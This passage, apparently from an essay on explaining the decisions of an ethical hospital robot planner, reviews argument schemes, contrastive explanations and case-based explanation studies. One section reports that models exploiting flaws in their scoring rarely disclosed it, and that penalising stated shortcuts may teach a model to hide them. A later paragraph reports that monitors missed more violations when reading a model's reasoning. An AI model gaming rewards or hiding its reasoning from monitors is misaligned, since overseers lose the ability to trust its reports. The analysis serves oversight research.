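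Switching between ethical theories isn't necessarily a fault. In a separate test, models that reasoned step by step were right 60.8% of the time when they could draw on any theory, and 53.4% when they had to keep to one. People also move between duties and consequences when they weigh a hard choice. But if a model switches, a justification that summarizes its reasoning as "safety outweighed secrecy" could leave out most of the considerations in the earlier steps. Huang and colleagues also found that less stable responses were easier to change through persuasion, which matters if a patient can argue with the robot.

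### Penalising a bad reason

Penalising a model for writing that it took a shortcut could teach it either to stop taking shortcuts or to stop mentioning them. If it only stopped mentioning them, someone who judged it by its written reasoning would wrongly think its behaviour had improved.

Models may fail to disclose shortcuts even without such a penalty. The Decoder reports that when models in the Anthropic study learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, they disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases. Google avoids using the programs that monitor a model's reasoning as a training signal, so that the reasoning stays useful for oversight, according to an extract from its safety report in *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on the Google model of that name. An OpenAI study described in Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* is somewhat reassuring, because the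 13 models tested could reshape their reasoning on request at most about 15% of the time. But that study tested whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, not what a penalty might teach them.

A hospital could run into the same problem. Suppose staff give a learning robot a poor rating whenever its log shows that it passed a patient to save time. The robot might learn to stop for patients, or to write a different reason in the log. Rating the robot's actions from video and leaving the log out of training would be safer. A conventional planner that automatically records its plan costs and rejected plans doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't learn what to put in its records.

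### Asking why

A log is useful only if people can question it. Mahesar and Parsons (2020), in *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning*, define five standard forms of argument for explaining a plan, with a question that each one answers. They illustrate them with a robot stacking blocks, but the questions work for the hospital robot too:

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Is the plan possible? | These actions, in this order, lead from the present state to the goal |
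| Is this action possible? | A call requires only a phone signal, which the robot has, and it gets the patient help |
| Are these simultaneous actions possible? | The robot can call while it drives, because neither action interferes with the other |
| Is this state possible? | "A nurse is on the way" becomes true as an effect of the call |
| Is this goal achievable? | The call leads to a state in which the patient gets help |

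A program could take all these answers from the planning model, so they would be faithful to it. A person could start with the whole plan and then ask about any step that seems doubtful.

Mahesar and Parsons represent each question as an attack on the plan and each answer as an attack on the question. Every question about a plan that works has an answer, so Dung's rules always accept such a plan. Mahesar and Parsons conclude that the rules accept a plan exactly when the explanation is "acceptable to the user", but they derive this from the definitions and did not ask any users.

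A patient might well find the explanation unacceptable, because all five questions are about whether the robot *can* do something. Driving past the patient and calling a nurse would both pass. The critical questions in Atkinson and colleagues' scheme fill part of this gap, with questions such as whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action harms another value. A useful system would need both sets of questions, and its designers would have to accept that the robot may sometimes have no good answer.

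### Asking why not

People often question a choice by naming an alternative, as in "Why didn't you just stay with me?" Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, built a system that works out the alternative and compares it with the original:

1. A person suggests a change to the plan, such as replacing one action with another.
2. The system adds the suggestion to the planning problem as a constraint.
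3. The same planner solves the new problem.
4. The system checks that the new plan would also work in the original problem.
5. It tests both plans against an ethical principle that the person has chosen, using the method from Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, and explains how the results differ.

In their example, a care robot wants an elderly man named Frank to exercise. Frank has grown fond of the robot, so it could falsely tell him that it will be scrapped unless he stays healthy. It could also beg him to exercise. If the robot plans to lie and someone suggests begging, the system replies that the original plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, and that begging is permissible because it is not bad.

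The planner constructs the missing plan when a person asks about it. This fixes a weakness of systems that compare only the plans on a short list, such as the data-transfer planner. But the person has to think of the plan, and a patient may not know what else a robot can do.

The comparison is also only as informative as the labels in the model. "Lying to Frank is bad" repeats what a designer entered, and the explanation doesn't mention whether begging would persuade Frank to exercise. Suppose the patient with the bumped head asks why the robot didn't stay, and a reviewer tests both plans with the do-no-harm principle. If the only harm on the designer's list is a broken confidence, the principle permits staying but not calling a nurse. The test seems to support the patient, even though the robot can't treat bleeding inside the skull. That danger doesn't count under the principle because the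 robot didn't cause it.

The original plan and the alternative also start from the same description of the world. If the camera program mistook a bag for a head, both plans will include the mistake, so comparing them won't reveal it. Krarup and colleagues intended to test whether their explanations help people understand the ethics of plans, but reported no results.

### What makes a case convincing?

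Researchers have run experiments with human participants to test explanations that cite past cases. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson used records of 85 people leaving a pub to predict whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The program found the most similar person in its records, using features such as how much they had drunk and whether they had eaten, and predicted the same result. Each of the 89 participants saw 12 predictions and was not told that about half were wrong.

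Each prediction came with the most similar case in one of four formats:

- the case alone
- the case with a table of similarities and differences
- the case with the same information as text
- the case with a counterexample, meaning the most similar person who had the opposite result

Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation gave good information about how the system decided, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system in future. Ratings did not differ significantly by whether participants had entered all the facts at once or answered a series of questions that led to the matching case. After Gates and colleagues adjusted for the closeness of the match and for wrong predictions, the counterexample format scored roughly 0.25 to 0.4 points lower than each of the other formats on all three measures.

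A designer who wanted a convincing robot would therefore leave out the counterexample. For the patient with the bumped head, the robot would show the case of the visitor on a blood thinner and omit the earlier patient whose secret the staff had kept. But a person would need the omitted case to ask whether the robot had chosen the right precedent.

Lower ratings could also mean that the counterexamples were working, since about half of the predictions were wrong and participants had good reason to distrust the system. Gates and colleagues found that wrong predictions affected the ratings, and the results hint that people rated those predictions lower, though the researchers don't claim this. They also don't report whether counterexamples lowered the ratings of wrong predictions more than those of right ones, which we would need to know to tell whether the counterexamples worked. None of the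 four formats got a negative average rating, even though the system was about as accurate as a coin toss.

### Does a convincing explanation expose a bad decision?

A rating of how convincing an explanation is can't answer this. In an invented example, staff review 100 decisions by the robot, 20 of which are bad:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good decisions that staff approve | 60 of 80 | 75 of 80 |
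| Bad decisions that staff reject | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Correct judgements in all | 72 | 80 |

The explanations make staff more accurate overall, and staff would probably call them helpful, but staff also approve 15 bad decisions instead of 8. Researchers need to report results for good and bad decisions separately because overall accuracy doesn't show this increase.

Gates and colleagues summarise some earlier studies that used more relevant measures. In one by Dónal Doyle and colleagues, which covered medical advice as well as alcohol limits, counterexamples had little effect overall but helped when participants thought a recommendation was wrong. In another, with 184 participants, case-based explanations mainly affected how people understood a program's mistakes. In a third, explanations of what would have changed a result helped people predict an AI system's behaviour slightly better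 than explanations of what caused it. These findings are a reason to keep counterexamples and "what if" questions, even if they make a system less persuasive.

*Position* cites an estimate that researchers have tested fewer than 1% of methods for explaining AI on whether people understand them. Automatic checkers can miss more violations when they read a model's reasoning. In a British test that Exame reports, a model checking another model for violations missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning.

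A better study of an ethical planner would plant known faults in its justifications. Researchers could give hospital staff a set of justifications, some with a wrong factor, some with a poor precedent and some with a missing argument, then record which faults the staff found. I expect they would find few of the wrong factors unless they could also see the video, because those justifications would read just like sound ones.

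### Contesting a decision

Formal argument is useful here because it gives an objection a definite target and effect. For example, the patient might tell the robot, "It was my bag that hit the door."

1. Before the patient speaks, no successful attack counts against the argument for calling a nurse, so the system accepts it.
2. The patient's statement attacks the claim that they hit their head. If nothing attacks the statement, the system rejects the argument for calling.
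3. A member of staff watches the video and sees the patient's head strike the door. This attacks the patient's statement, and the system accepts the argument for calling again.

Anyone can follow these steps and see which claim changed the result. Staff could also search the log for other decisions that relied on the same camera program or precedent. A language model might change its answer after the same objection, but it would be hard to tell whether the new fact or the patient's insistence had caused the change.

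The main objection to this approach is that its clarity depends on the inputs. Suppose the patient wants secrecy because the nurse on duty is a relative who would tell the family. The system has recorded SECRECY but not the reason. If patients can dispute only the items already in the log, this patient has nothing to dispute, because every item is true. The patient needs a way to add a new argument, such as "call a different nurse", and the planner must be able to act on it.

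Someone must also decide which objections to admit. If the system always accepts the patient's word, a person confused after a blow to the head could cancel the call by denying the injury. If it demands proof, it will reject a correct objection from a patient who has no evidence. Dung's rules can't settle this because they apply only to arguments already in the framework. In GRACE, there may be no argument to dispute, because a separate module makes the choice when two moral rules conflict and neither has priority.

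A patient's objection is more useful before the robot acts than after. The robot could first announce its reason: "I'm going to call a nurse because I think you hit your head. Is that right?" This would take a few seconds and let the patient correct the link that is hardest to check later. If the patient objects only after the call, staff can correct the record and stop the decision from becoming a precedent, but the nurse will already know the secret.
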